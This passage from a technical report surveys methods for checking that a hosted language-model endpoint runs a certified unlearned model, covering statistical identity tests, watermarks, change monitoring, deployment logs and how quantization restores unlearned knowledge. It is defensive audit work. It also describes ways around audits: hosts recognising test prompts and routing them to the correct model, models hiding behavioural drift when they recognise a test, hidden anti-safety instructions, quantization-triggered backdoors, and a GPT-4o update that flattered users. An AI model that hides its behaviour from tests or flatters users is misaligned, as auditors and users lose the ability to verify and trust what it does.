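Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, introduced the test that most later work uses for comparison. It takes two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where both have the same token. The distance between the endpoint and the reference copy is then

D = s(R, R) + s(E, E) − 2·s(R, E)

where s(R, R) is the average count for pairs of reference answers, s(E, E) the average for pairs of endpoint answers, and s(R, E) the average for mixed pairs. Suppose the reference copy answers "the virus spreads" and "the virus mutates", while the endpoint answers "a virus spreads" and "a virus grows". With one token per word, each side's own pair matches in 2 positions. The four mixed pairs match in 2, 1, 1 and 1, an average of 1.25, so D = 2 + 2 − 2.5 = 1.5.

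To find out whether a D of 1.5 is large, the tester shuffles the answers between the two sides many times and recalculates D each time. The test flags the endpoint if the real D exceeds 95% of the shuffled values. Four answers are too few for this test, so Gao and colleagues used 25 Wikipedia prompts with an average of ten answers each. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized models and models with a watermark, which is a hidden statistical pattern in word choice.

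They then tried the test on 31 commercial endpoints that nine companies ran in summer 2024 for four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that didn't match those from the weights Meta had published. Only two of the nine companies disclosed an optimization that could change the answers. One company, Perplexity, failed on every model, and the answers from its version of Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Each audit cost less than a dollar. These results are two years old, and a failed test shows only that the answers differ. The cause could be a cheaper model, a wrong setting or an added instruction.

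### Partial substitution

A host can weaken the test by using a different model for only some requests. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from 8-bit copies with answers from the full models. On smaller models, the token-matching test detected the substitution less than 20% of the time, even when every answer came from the 8-bit copy. On larger models, the detection rate fell to about 5%, the same as the false-alarm rate, when one answer in five came from the 8-bit copy.

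They also tried several simpler methods:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Train a classifier to recognise each model's style | 49–52% correct on 8-bit copies, where chance is 50% |
| Ask the model what it is | Under 5% success on questions about size or quantization |
| Compare benchmark scores | 78.2% for Llama 3 70B and 77.8% for its 8-bit copy on a general knowledge test |
| Switch off random sampling and look for identical text | No exact match between hosts and a local copy across 100 questions |

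Log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to its tokens, give a much stronger signal. They vary slightly with the GPU and the serving software even when the weights are right, so the tester has to allow for that. The host also decides whether to return them with the text. In March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned them for the 20 most probable tokens at each position, while Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock service returned none.

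A host that recognises a test can defeat any of these methods. It can compare incoming prompts with known benchmark questions, send the matches to the correct model and send all other prompts to the cheaper one. Sending the same prompt ten times, as the token-matching test does, makes the tester easy to spot.

### Ranking one answer among a hundred

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, avoid the repetition by sending the hosted model 100 ordinary prompts, once each. They generate 100 answers to each prompt on the reference copy, then use the copy to score the answers from both models by how unexpected their tokens are. At each position, the copy ranks all possible tokens from most to least probable, and an answer's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks.

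If the endpoint's answer scores higher than 62 of the 100 reference answers, its rank is 0.62. The ranks for the 100 prompts should spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the endpoint runs the same model as the reference copy. With a different model, they may bunch together, for example near 1 if the endpoint's wording is often unlikely under the reference copy. A standard statistical test measures how far the ranks depart from an even spread.

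Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests answered by the other model from 0% to 100% and averaged the statistical power over that range. The token-matching test used the same number of requests.

| Hidden change | Rank test | Token-matching test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
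| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Hidden instructions to ignore safety rules, six cases | 0.858–0.895 | 0.753–0.816 |

The false-alarm rate was 5%, so values around 0.05 mean the test found nothing. Neither test reliably detects 8-bit copies of Mistral or Gemma.

The rank test was less affected by a formatting fault on a live service. Hugging Face's endpoint for Mistral left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. The token-matching test, which compared characters in this experiment, flagged the endpoint every time, but in only 21% of trials after Zhu and colleagues restored the space. They had not tried the rank test against a host that knows how the test works and diverts the prompts most likely to expose the host.

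### API-TAIL

Honest hosts also choose their own temperature, penalize repeated words and add default instructions, usually without documenting any of it. A test that compares every host with one reference set-up will wrongly flag some honest ones, but tolerating every set-up may leave the test with little power to detect substitution. In *API-TAIL*, published in October, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) try to separate the effects of a host's settings from those of partial substitution. An honest host's settings shift all of its answers together, whereas partial substitution adds a few answers that stand out from the rest.

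Their main audits send 200 different prompts, once each, and have four steps:

1. Score each answer with the reference copy.
2. Find the temperature at which the 200 scores add up to as near zero as possible.
3. At that temperature, count the answers that score above 3.
4. Flag the endpoint if the count is above a threshold.

The score measures how surprising an answer is, compared with what the reference copy would have written itself:

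z(T) = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprisal of the token at position t, which is the negative logarithm of its probability under the copy at temperature T. Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance of the surprisal at that position when the token is sampled from the copy. For example, if an answer has a total surprisal of 55, and tokens sampled from the copy at the same positions would have a mean total of 34 with a variance of 36, then z = (55 − 34)/6 = 3.5, and the answer counts.

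The second step tries every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01. This removes the shift that an undisclosed setting causes. Without this step, the power dropped to zero in three of the four main tests. To set the threshold, Mei and colleagues simulated honest audits under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. For each configuration, they found the count that 95% of audits stayed within, then took the highest of these counts. The thresholds ranged from 5 to 8 answers out of 200.

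They measured false alarms on 26 honest endpoints for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Google's Gemma-4-31B-it. The worst endpoint failed 6.9% of audits. To measure power, they mixed real answers from another model's endpoint with answers they generated from the claimed model. The table gives the power at 200 requests when the other model supplies 10% of the answers. Short answers had at most 30 tokens and used a fixed temperature. Long answers had up to 400 tokens and used the host's default settings.

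| Claimed model | Model behind 10% of answers | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, through an outside host | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, through its developer's platform | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |

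The test was weakest in the second row, where it almost never detected Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed model, in long answers from its developer's platform. Increasing that release's share to 25% and the number of requests to 400 raised the test's power to only 0.07. The same release was much easier to detect through another host, so serving settings may be enough to hide a closely related model. An original model and its unlearned version are likely to be even more similar than these two releases on most subjects.

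Mei and colleagues report zero power for both the token-matching test and the rank test on short answers, with the closest Qwen and Gemma substitutes at 10%. However, they built their own versions of both tests and recalibrated them to tolerate the same range of honest settings. In the main comparison, the token-matching test had two answers per prompt instead of ten. A separate check on Qwen with ten answers also found zero power. No independent team has yet repeated the comparison.

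API-TAIL's standard for an honest endpoint is also looser than a removal certificate needs. Its legitimate configurations include 8-bit and 4-bit weights, and endpoints with 4-bit weights passed when the answers were short. The auditor in the invented case never tested a 4-bit copy, so a pass would not show that the certificate applies.

### A watermark in the reasoning summary

Some services return a short summary of the model's reasoning along with each answer. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, October 2026) describes a way to watermark these summaries. The auditor secretly assigns each model about 30% of the vocabulary and trains an adapter that makes the model favour those words in its summaries. Later, the auditor counts the words in a published summary and checks whether they fit the model the host claims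 to run.

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the test detected an average of 99.9% of substitutions on maths problems, 97.5% on general questions and 100% on programming. Rewriting the summaries through another language lowered the average on maths to 79%. In the worst case, a host that trained a different model to imitate the watermark got 63% of its summaries accepted.

This is only partly a test from outside, because the host has to run the auditor's adapter. It also checks only the summary, so a host could use one model for the summary and another for the answer. A more basic weakness for the invented developer is that Zhang and colleagues define a model's identity by its family and size, which are the same for the certified and the original model. An adapter trained for the certified model would therefore fit the original, which might well produce an acceptable watermark.

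### Hosts of open-weight models in practice

Developers of open-weight models have reason to check hosts, since users blame the model when a host runs it badly. The Chinese company Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi models and also sells access to them. In *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), it said that Kimi K2 performed inconsistently across hosts. Its verifier focuses on tool calls, which are structured requests to outside software. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the verifier sends Moonshot's prompts to a host and records when the model stops to call a tool and what it requests. It then compares these results with those from Moonshot's service.

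According to a mirrored copy of Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, Moonshot's service called a tool 1,958 times in a test on 15 November 2025. Another host, Fireworks, called a tool 1,703 times with the same model. Moonshot's own faster version also differed slightly, with 1,984 calls.

Moonshot AI released a broader set of six checks with Kimi K2.6. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces many early complaints to wrong sampling settings, but also reports widespread differences between outside hosts and Moonshot's own service on a public benchmark. One check uses long maths answers, which expose quantization damage that short tests miss. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot competes with the hosts it grades, so its rankings deserve some caution.

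Some hosts fail for innocent reasons. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an account of debugging Kimi K2's tool calls, advises hosts to use versions of the model with updated chat templates. A host with the right weights but an old template could fail the verifier.

More recent surveys suggest that disclosure is still patchy. Among the 36 endpoints that Mei and colleagues could classify, ten used 4-bit weights, were documented as adding their own instructions, or ignored the requested temperature. Mei and colleagues also cite two 2026 studies that found deceptive claims about models and opaque routing at companies that resell access to them. These findings show that a model's name on an endpoint is weak evidence of what runs there, though they don't show that anyone has replaced an unlearned model with its original.

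### Why ordinary questions may reveal little

Ordinary questions have the same problem here as replayed logs, because the certified model is meant to differ from the original only on virology. Real removal methods vary greatly in how close they come to this.

Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, trained classifiers to tell original models from versions without WMDP's hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge. They compared two removal methods. RMU scrambles the model's internal representation of hazardous text. NPO trains the model away from its earlier responses to such text. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy from the text of an answer alone, where chance is 50%.

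| Model and method | Hazardous questions | General knowledge questions | Everyday conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, RMU | 93% | 79% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, RMU | 95% | 77% | 65% |
| Yi 34B, RMU | 94% | 96% | 87% |

On Zephyr 7B, a smaller model, the classifier for RMU scored 91% on hazardous questions but only 54% on general knowledge. The classifier for NPO scored 99–100% on every type of question. NPO was so easy to detect partly because it had damaged the model's ordinary answers, and a removal that does less damage is harder to detect from outside.

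In a related experiment, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on programming examples. The token-matching test detected the change on Wikipedia prompts with more than 50% power after only 42 training steps. The researchers suggest that the effects of full fine-tuning are hard to confine to one subject, and mention unlearning as a case where this may matter.

Testing many answers can make up for a weak classifier. Suppose the classifier's 54% accuracy on Zephyr reflects a real difference, and its mistakes are independent and equally likely for both models. About 420 general knowledge answers would then be enough to detect a host that always used the original model, with 95% power and a 5% false-alarm rate. With 91% accuracy on hazardous questions, three answers to those questions would be enough. If the host used the original for a random one in ten requests, the test would need about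 42,000 general knowledge answers. If it sent only virology questions to the original, ordinary prompts would not detect this, however many were used.

Training such a classifier also requires answers from both models, but the public has no copy of the original. The rank test and API-TAIL need only the certified weights, but their main experiments don't include a model and its unlearned version, so their power in this case is unknown.

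### Questions about the removed subject

Questions on virology give the tester the most information per request. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the original Yi 34B answered a question about plague at length, while the version unlearned with RMU produced a broken string of words. If the endpoint answers fluently where the certified weights produce nonsense, the tester doesn't need elaborate statistics to tell them apart.

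A correct answer from the endpoint still has two very different explanations. The host may have substituted the original model, or it may be running the certified model and the removal failed. The tester can start to separate these by putting the same prompt, with the same settings, to the reference copy:

| Endpoint gives the answer | Reference copy gives the answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
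| Yes | Yes | The removal failed, or the prompt contained the facts |
| Yes | No | The host runs another model or adds material, such as search results |
| No | Yes | The removal failed, and the host blocks the answer |
| No | No | The host runs the certified model, or another one that refuses |

The tester should question the reference copy more than once, because a model may produce a suppressed fact only occasionally. If 100 independent tries all fail to produce the fact, the tester can be 95% confident that the copy produces it less than 3% of the time with that prompt. The tester should also repeat the question at the endpoint, since a single correct answer could be a lucky guess.

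The last row of the table is the most common outcome and the least informative. Many hosts put a filter in front of the model that blocks questions about dangerous biology, so the customer gets the same refusal whichever model is behind it. If the filter allows it, the tester can ask about harmless facts from the same field that the auditor found the certified model had lost after removal. The questions should be new, because a host could recognise WMDP questions and send them to the certified model.

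### Closed models

All three statistical tests depend on a reference copy, and the public has none if the developer keeps the weights secret. Cai and colleagues note the same limit for checks on log probabilities. An auditor can run all three tests if the developer lets it keep the certified checkpoint. Without the weights, it can still run the token-matching test on reference answers that it generated and stored during the audit, as long as it kept the prompts secret until it used them. The rank test and API-TAIL need the certified model itself, because they use it to score the endpoint's own answers.

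A rougher check needs only the score in the certificate. Suppose the certified model got 26% of a set of four-option virology questions right, and the original gets 60%. If an auditor sends the endpoint 25 of these questions and flags it for 11 or more correct answers, they will wrongly flag the certified model about 4% of the time and catch the original about 97% of the time. This works even if the host sends only virology questions to the original, as long as the host doesn't recognise the test and the original doesn't refuse to answer. But a high score could again mean that the removal failed, and someone has to test the certified weights on the same questions to find out.

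Without the auditor's help, customers can compare a closed endpoint's answers only with its earlier ones. This may reveal a change, but not whether the endpoint was running the certified model at the start.

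## Detecting and recording unannounced changes

In the months after an auditor confirms that an endpoint runs the certified checkpoint, the host can replace the model, its settings or the software around it without changing the name that customers use. Customers need a way to detect these changes, and an honest host needs a way to show what it ran and when.

### One name, several models

The model name in a customer's request may be that of a snapshot, which is one fixed version of a model, or an alias, which the host can switch from one snapshot to a newer one. According to Tech Dev Notes (2026), a copy of Google's list of changes, the alias gemini-flash-latest moved to Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May 2026. Nine days later, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.5 Instant that kept the same name.

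Two requests for the same model name can also reach different models on the same day. Some services use a router, a program that picks a model for each request, as ChatGPT did when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Hosts tend to introduce changes in stages, so a small group of customers gets the new version first.

The serving software can change while the weights stay the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran on the platform X with altered hidden instructions. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the third.

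### What the developers promise

The three largest American developers publish different promises about their model names.

| Company | Fixed names | Moving names | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Weights and configuration do not change | Short aliases for models before the 4.6 generation | New versions get new names |
| Google | Stable models "usually don't change" | "Latest" aliases, which move at every release | Two weeks by email, for breaking changes |
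| OpenAI | Advises customers to pin a version | Some aliases and "latest" variants | Six months before retiring a standard model, three for specialised variants, as little as two weeks for previews |

Anthropic's promise is the closest to what a certificate needs, but the company's *Model IDs and versioning* says that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change under a fixed name, occasionally with small effects on behaviour. Google restricts its notice to breaking changes, a condition that its earlier wording did not include.

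The notice periods in OpenAI's *Deprecations* cover the retirement of models, so they don't require the company to announce when an alias moves to another model. In *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user asks when an alias changed, and another replies that some aliases move without any announcement.

### Fallback to a second model

Fallback matters more for a removal certificate than the other mechanisms do because it can affect the very questions the certificate covers. Several of Anthropic's models have safety classifiers that can decline a request. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes an option that then passes the declined request to another model. API customers have to switch this option on.

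If the hypothetical developer added a similar classifier, it would send most virology questions to a fallback model, which the auditor may never have examined. The certified model would then answer few questions on the subject its certificate covers. The fallback model therefore needs its own certificate, or the host has to switch off fallback for that subject.

Anthropic's responses identify the model that answered, but a customer may have to check beyond the start of the response. If the classifier is triggered halfway through a streamed answer, a second model continues the text. The start of the response still names the requested model, and a marker inside the response shows the handover. For about an hour afterwards, requests in the same conversation may go straight to the second model, even if they are harmless.

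Anthropic's disclosure of the Claude Fable 5 fallback has been controversial. Tech Jacks Solutions, a secondary source, reports that the company apologised for disclosing the fallback only in a technical document, and made it visible on 11 June 2026.

Auditors can make the same mistake. The evaluation software from UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, has a fallback option, and an auditor who switches it on could record a second model's answers as those of the model under test.

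### Two incidents in 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April, after complaints. The product kept the name GPT-4o throughout.

Anthropic took much longer that summer to resolve three overlapping faults in its serving systems, which it describes in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

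| Fault | Began | Affected | Main fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | 5 August | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | 4 September |
| A wrong setting made unlikely tokens probable, such as Thai characters in English answers | 25 August | Some requests to Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 2 September |
| New sampling code exposed a compiler bug that could drop the most probable token | Late August | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

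Anthropic opened an investigation in late August, about three weeks after the routing fault began, and published its account on 17 September. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change had made the fault much worse. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

Anthropic says its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that would have shown the faults. The wrong setting and the compiler bug affected how the system chose tokens, so a digest of the weights would have matched throughout.

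### Repeated measurement with fixed prompts

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, drew attention to the subject in 2023 by reporting large differences in accuracy, formatting and safety behaviour between the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton objected that changed behaviour is not the same as lost capability. In the programming test, for example, the June version of GPT-4 wrapped its code in formatting marks, and the test failed any answer that did not run exactly as written. The March and June versions were also openly released as separate versions, so the comparison was not evidence of an unannounced change.

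Current monitors ask only whether the endpoint still behaves as it did. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe one that works in four steps:

1. Send a fixed set of prompts, 800 short requests in all, and convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The result is a fingerprint of the endpoint.
2. Take a new fingerprint every few hours.
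3. Measure its distance from the first one, and judge that distance by shuffling answers, as in the token-matching test.
4. Combine the evidence from all the checks so far, and declare a change when it passes a threshold.

The last step is a change-point test. Without it, a monitor that checked hourly with a false-alarm rate of 5% would raise about 438 false alarms a year. Leshin and colleagues use e-values, scores that average at most 1 when nothing has changed. If a monitor multiplies the scores from independent checks, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 without a change. Raising the threshold above 20 lowers that chance but delays detection of a real change.

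In controlled tests, the monitor detected a different model family, a newer version, other serving software and 8-bit quantization at the next fingerprint. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 fingerprints to detect. On live services in November 2025, Moonshot's own endpoint for one version of Kimi K2 was completely stable, while nearly every fingerprint of DeepInfra's endpoint for the same model registered as a change. An alarm can have a harmless cause. When the monitor flagged the host Parasail that December, the company confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed.

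### Cheaper monitoring

Where a host returns log probabilities, monitoring can cost almost nothing. The method of Chauvin and colleagues sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply and records the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These values fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the monitor averages them over a number of requests and compares two periods:

S = (1/n) · Σ|āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

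Here n is the number of tokens, and āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in the earlier and later periods. If one token goes from −0.5 to −1.9 and another from −2.0 to −0.8, then S = (1.4 + 1.2)/2 = 1.3.

To measure sensitivity, the team made 290 slightly altered versions of five small models by fine-tuning them, deleting weights or adding noise. The table gives each method's score for telling altered models from unaltered ones (0.5 is chance) and the cost of hourly checks at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

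| Method | Score | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Token-matching test | 0.670 | $146 |

The log-probability method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, but it was much weaker on adapters, which change the model less. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, returned log probabilities.

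The team also monitored 189 live endpoints hourly for more than four months in 2025. It found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models and none among OpenAI's 19 endpoints. These were probably the larger changes, because the alarm went off only when S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Lambda and Nebius, two of the hosts the team asked, declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

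*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for endpoints that return only text. The tester looks for prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely output. At temperature zero, the endpoint sometimes returns one and sometimes the other. Even a slight change to the weights can break the tie, after which only one appears.

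A monitor that sends five such prompts three times each scored 0.9 on a similar set of altered models, at a cost of $2.20 a year. If both tokens were equally likely each time, an unchanged model would give three identical replies to each of the five prompts about once in 1,000 checks. With hourly checks, this would happen about nine times a year, so a monitor should repeat a surprising result before it raises an alarm.

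This method found lasting changes at 8 of 53 live endpoints over 23 days. According to Together AI's public record, one of them occurred on 29 January 2026, when the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many weights. Anyone relying on a certificate for the older model would then have been using an untested model under the old name.

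### What a monitor can miss

A monitor compares an endpoint only with that endpoint's earlier behavior, so the auditor should take the first fingerprint while it has independent evidence that the certified checkpoint is loaded.

The auditor should also keep that fingerprint for as long as the certificate runs. Leshin and colleagues' monitor adopts the newest fingerprint as its baseline after each change, which is sensible for tracking stability. With a certificate, however, a switch to the original model would cause one alarm and then look normal. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that statistical guarantees may need to be suspended and rebuilt after a detected change.

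These monitors should be good at detecting a complete switch from the certified model to the original, even with prompts unrelated to virology, because unlearning takes more than one step of training. However, neither study by Chauvin and colleagues tested an unlearned model. The monitors would also miss a host that sends only virology questions to the original, because a prompt such as the letter "x" would always reach the certified model.

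Changes that affect only a small share of requests are also hard to detect. At the initial rate of Anthropic's routing fault, about 6 of the 800 requests in a fingerprint would have gone to the wrong servers, compared with 128 at the peak.

A monitor for a removal certificate should include questions on the removed subject and score them separately. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), deliberately induced changes appeared mainly in particular kinds of behaviour, and a single overall score would have missed them. Letting the model reason for a few hundred tokens before answering hid most of the drift. The paper's method cannot detect a change that a model hides because it recognises the test.

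### A deployment log

Outside monitoring can suggest when something changed, but the host knows what changed. To keep a certificate current, the host could record each deployment in an append-only log. For the invented developer, part of the log might look like this, with made-up digests:

| Start (UTC) | Manifest digest | Model | Share of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March, 09:00 | c41e07aa | Certified, 16-bit | 100% |
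| 3 June, 14:00 | c41e07aa | Certified, 16-bit | 95% |
| 3 June, 14:00 | 90b3d5f2 | 4-bit copy | 5% |
| 12 June, 16:30 | c41e07aa | Certified, 16-bit | 100% |

The share matters because a staged rollout that handles a small percentage of requests reaches a larger percentage of people. If the host assigned each request at random, a customer who sent 200 requests between 3 and 12 June would have had less than one chance in 28,000 of avoiding the 4-bit copy. To tell customers which answers came from that copy, the host would also have to attach the entry's digest to every response.

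Each entry should list the names that lead to the deployment, any adapters, the fallback model and the routing rules. It should also include a digest of the serving configuration, which covers the software version, number format, sampling settings and hidden instructions. Without these details, the record would contain no trace of Anthropic's faults or Grok's altered instructions. Recording hardware moves, like Parasail's, would let the auditor explain many harmless alarms.

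The host can make later edits to its records detectable by hashing each entry into a running digest, as an enclave does with its start-up measurements. It should publish the latest digest in a public log that it doesn't control, so that it can't show the auditor one history and customers another.

Each entry would come with a signed change notice stating the old and new digests, the kind of change, the start time and the planned share of traffic. The host should normally send the notice to the auditor before the change takes effect, so that the auditor can decide whether the certificate still applies. For an urgent security fix, the host could send the notice when it deploys the fix.

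### What the log proves

On its own, the log proves only that the host made certain statements by certain times and has not altered them since. The developer could enter the certified digest with a 100% share and send every virology question to the original model, and the log would not reveal it. If other evidence exposed this, the log would still be useful because the developer could not deny having signed a false statement.

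An attestation that covers the weights can confirm that one connection reaches the model in the current entry, but not what share of traffic that model serves. To test the share, the auditor can rerun a random sample of the period's requests on the declared checkpoint and compare the answers with those recorded. This works only if the traffic record is complete and the auditor can distinguish the declared model's answers from another model's.

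The outside monitor costs little to run and provides a second check on when changes happened. If it detects a lasting change on 20 June and the log has no entry for that day, the auditor knows which date to ask about and which answers to rerun.

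## Deciding whether a quantized version is covered

In the invented deployment log, a 4-bit copy handled 5% of the endpoint's traffic for nine days in June. The certificate could cover those answers only if the copy was made from the certified checkpoint and still lacked the virology knowledge. Each condition needs its own evidence, because quantizing the certified checkpoint can bring removed knowledge back, and a 4-bit copy of a different model might fail every virology question.

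### Repeating the conversion

If the developer states exactly how it made the 4-bit copy, the auditor can run the same conversion on the certified files and check that the result matches byte for byte. This check is called re-derivation. A match shows that nobody altered the weights during the conversion.

Publishers of quantized models rarely give enough information to repeat the conversion. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* examined the 200 most downloaded Hugging Face repositories of GGUF files in August 2026. GGUF is the format used by llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers. Two repositories held no model weights, and none of the other 198 recorded enough to repeat the conversion. For 148 of them, the source weights and any calibration data seemed to be available, and only a record of the conversion software was missing. GGUF has no field for that software's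 version or how it was compiled, and only 19 of the 198 model descriptions named the llama.cpp release.

The paper also reports a trial on eight files, one 4-bit and one 8-bit from each of four of these repositories. All four repositories come from one publisher, who discloses more than most. The published information was enough to reproduce one of the files. With two missing settings supplied, seven matched on an x86 PC and five on an Apple computer.

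The first missing setting was the recipe, which assigns a number format to each tensor. A label such as "Q4_K_M" refers to a standard preset, but the publisher had changed the preset for several models, keeping some tensors at 32 bits and storing others at 5, 6 or 8 bits. The second missing setting was floating-point contraction, which lets a compiler fuse a multiplication and an addition into one operation that rounds once instead of twice. The difference can change the scale that the converter picks for a block of weights, and therefore the numbers it stores. On the PC, contraction was off by default, so only the recipe had to be added.

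The eighth file came from an older llama.cpp release that adapts to the processor it is compiled on. None of six build configurations reproduced the file, and the closest one matched 170 of its 339 tensors. On the Apple computer, two of the 8-bit files also failed, each because one tensor used different codes for blocks of zeros, although the values were the same.

### What the conversion record must include

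To make re-derivation possible, whoever quantizes the model should sign a record with these items:

- the digest of the source weights, and of any intermediate 16-bit file that the converter read
- the number format of every tensor
- the calibration file and its digest
- the software release, compiler, processor type and build settings, including contraction
- the digests of the tokenizer, chat template and other metadata
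- the digests of the resulting tensors

The last item should cover the tensors as well as the whole file, because llama.cpp's converter can write a local file path into its output, which changes the file's digest but not the weights.

The calibration file specifies which weights the converter should round most carefully. The publisher makes it by running the model on sample text. In the trial, recalculating it from the same text reproduced none of its 186 entries exactly. The typical difference was only about 5 parts in 100,000, but quantizing with the new values changed 141 of 335 tensors. The publisher therefore has to supply the original file. Sharif's draft conversion record requires neither the calibration file nor the build settings.

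Publishers could make re-derivation easier by compiling the converter with contraction switched off. In one test in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, this produced identical files on both kinds of processor for all four formats. Switching contraction off raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by only 0.06%. As of September 2026, llama.cpp had not made this setting the default.

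An auditor should not accept a near match, because differences between honest builds can hide about two million small edits in a model with 1.5 billion weights. In one experiment, edits to the weights for a single word made a model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and three statistical checks missed them. Checking a random sample of the file is also a poor shortcut. If someone had altered 100 of the 27 million blocks in a 7-billion-weight model, the auditor would have to recompute about 800,000 blocks for a 95% chance of finding an altered one.

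The trial did not cover GPTQ, AWQ or bitsandbytes, three other common quantization tools. If their results can't be reproduced exactly, the developer could run the conversion in an enclave. The auditor could also quantize the certified checkpoint and publish the digests, so that anyone with the same file can check it against them.

Exact re-derivation shows that the conversion was done as claimed, but the result can still be harmful. Egashira and colleagues showed in 2025 that a publisher can prepare a full-precision model that misbehaves only after quantization. Re-derivation would reproduce the harmful file. Something similar can happen with unlearned models even when no one intends it.

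### How rounding undoes unlearning

In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues first reported that quantizing a model can restore knowledge it had unlearned. They tested 7-billion-weight models on MUSE, a benchmark that requires a model to forget either BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books. With unlearning methods that also protect other knowledge, the models retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization.

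Their explanation is that unlearning changes most weights very little, and rounding can erase such small changes. Suppose the weights in one block range from −0.08 to 0.08, a span of 0.16. Four bits can represent 16 values, which are 0.16/15 apart, or about 0.0107. Eight bits can represent 256 values, about 0.00063 apart. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.0301 to 0.0302, rounding gives these results:

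| | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weight | 0.0301 | 0.0302 |
| Stored with 8 bits | 0.0298 | 0.0304 |
| Stored with 4 bits | 0.0267 | 0.0267 |

This weight keeps its change at 8 bits and loses it at 4, but the outcome depends on where the weight lies between two rounding boundaries. If all positions are equally likely, a change of size δ alters the stored value with probability

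δ / Δ

where Δ is the step between stored values and δ is no larger than Δ. A change of 0.0001 therefore alters about 1% of the stored values at 4 bits and 16% at 8 bits. The other 99% or 84% are the same as if the developer had quantized the original model.

An auditor can't work out from these percentages how much knowledge returns. At 4 bits, each stored value that changes moves by a full step, about 107 times the original change. On average, these larger changes make up for the weights that don't move, though the result is much noisier. The quantized model might keep part of the removal, and only a test can show how much.

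### The half-step condition

*QUAIL* (Mishra and Mehreen, 2026) argues that a weight change must exceed half a step to survive quantization. By the formula above, however, a change of half a step has a 50% chance of altering the stored value, a smaller change still has some chance, and only a full step is certain to alter it. Half a step is the correct threshold if the weight starts exactly on a stored value, for instance because someone has already quantized the model.

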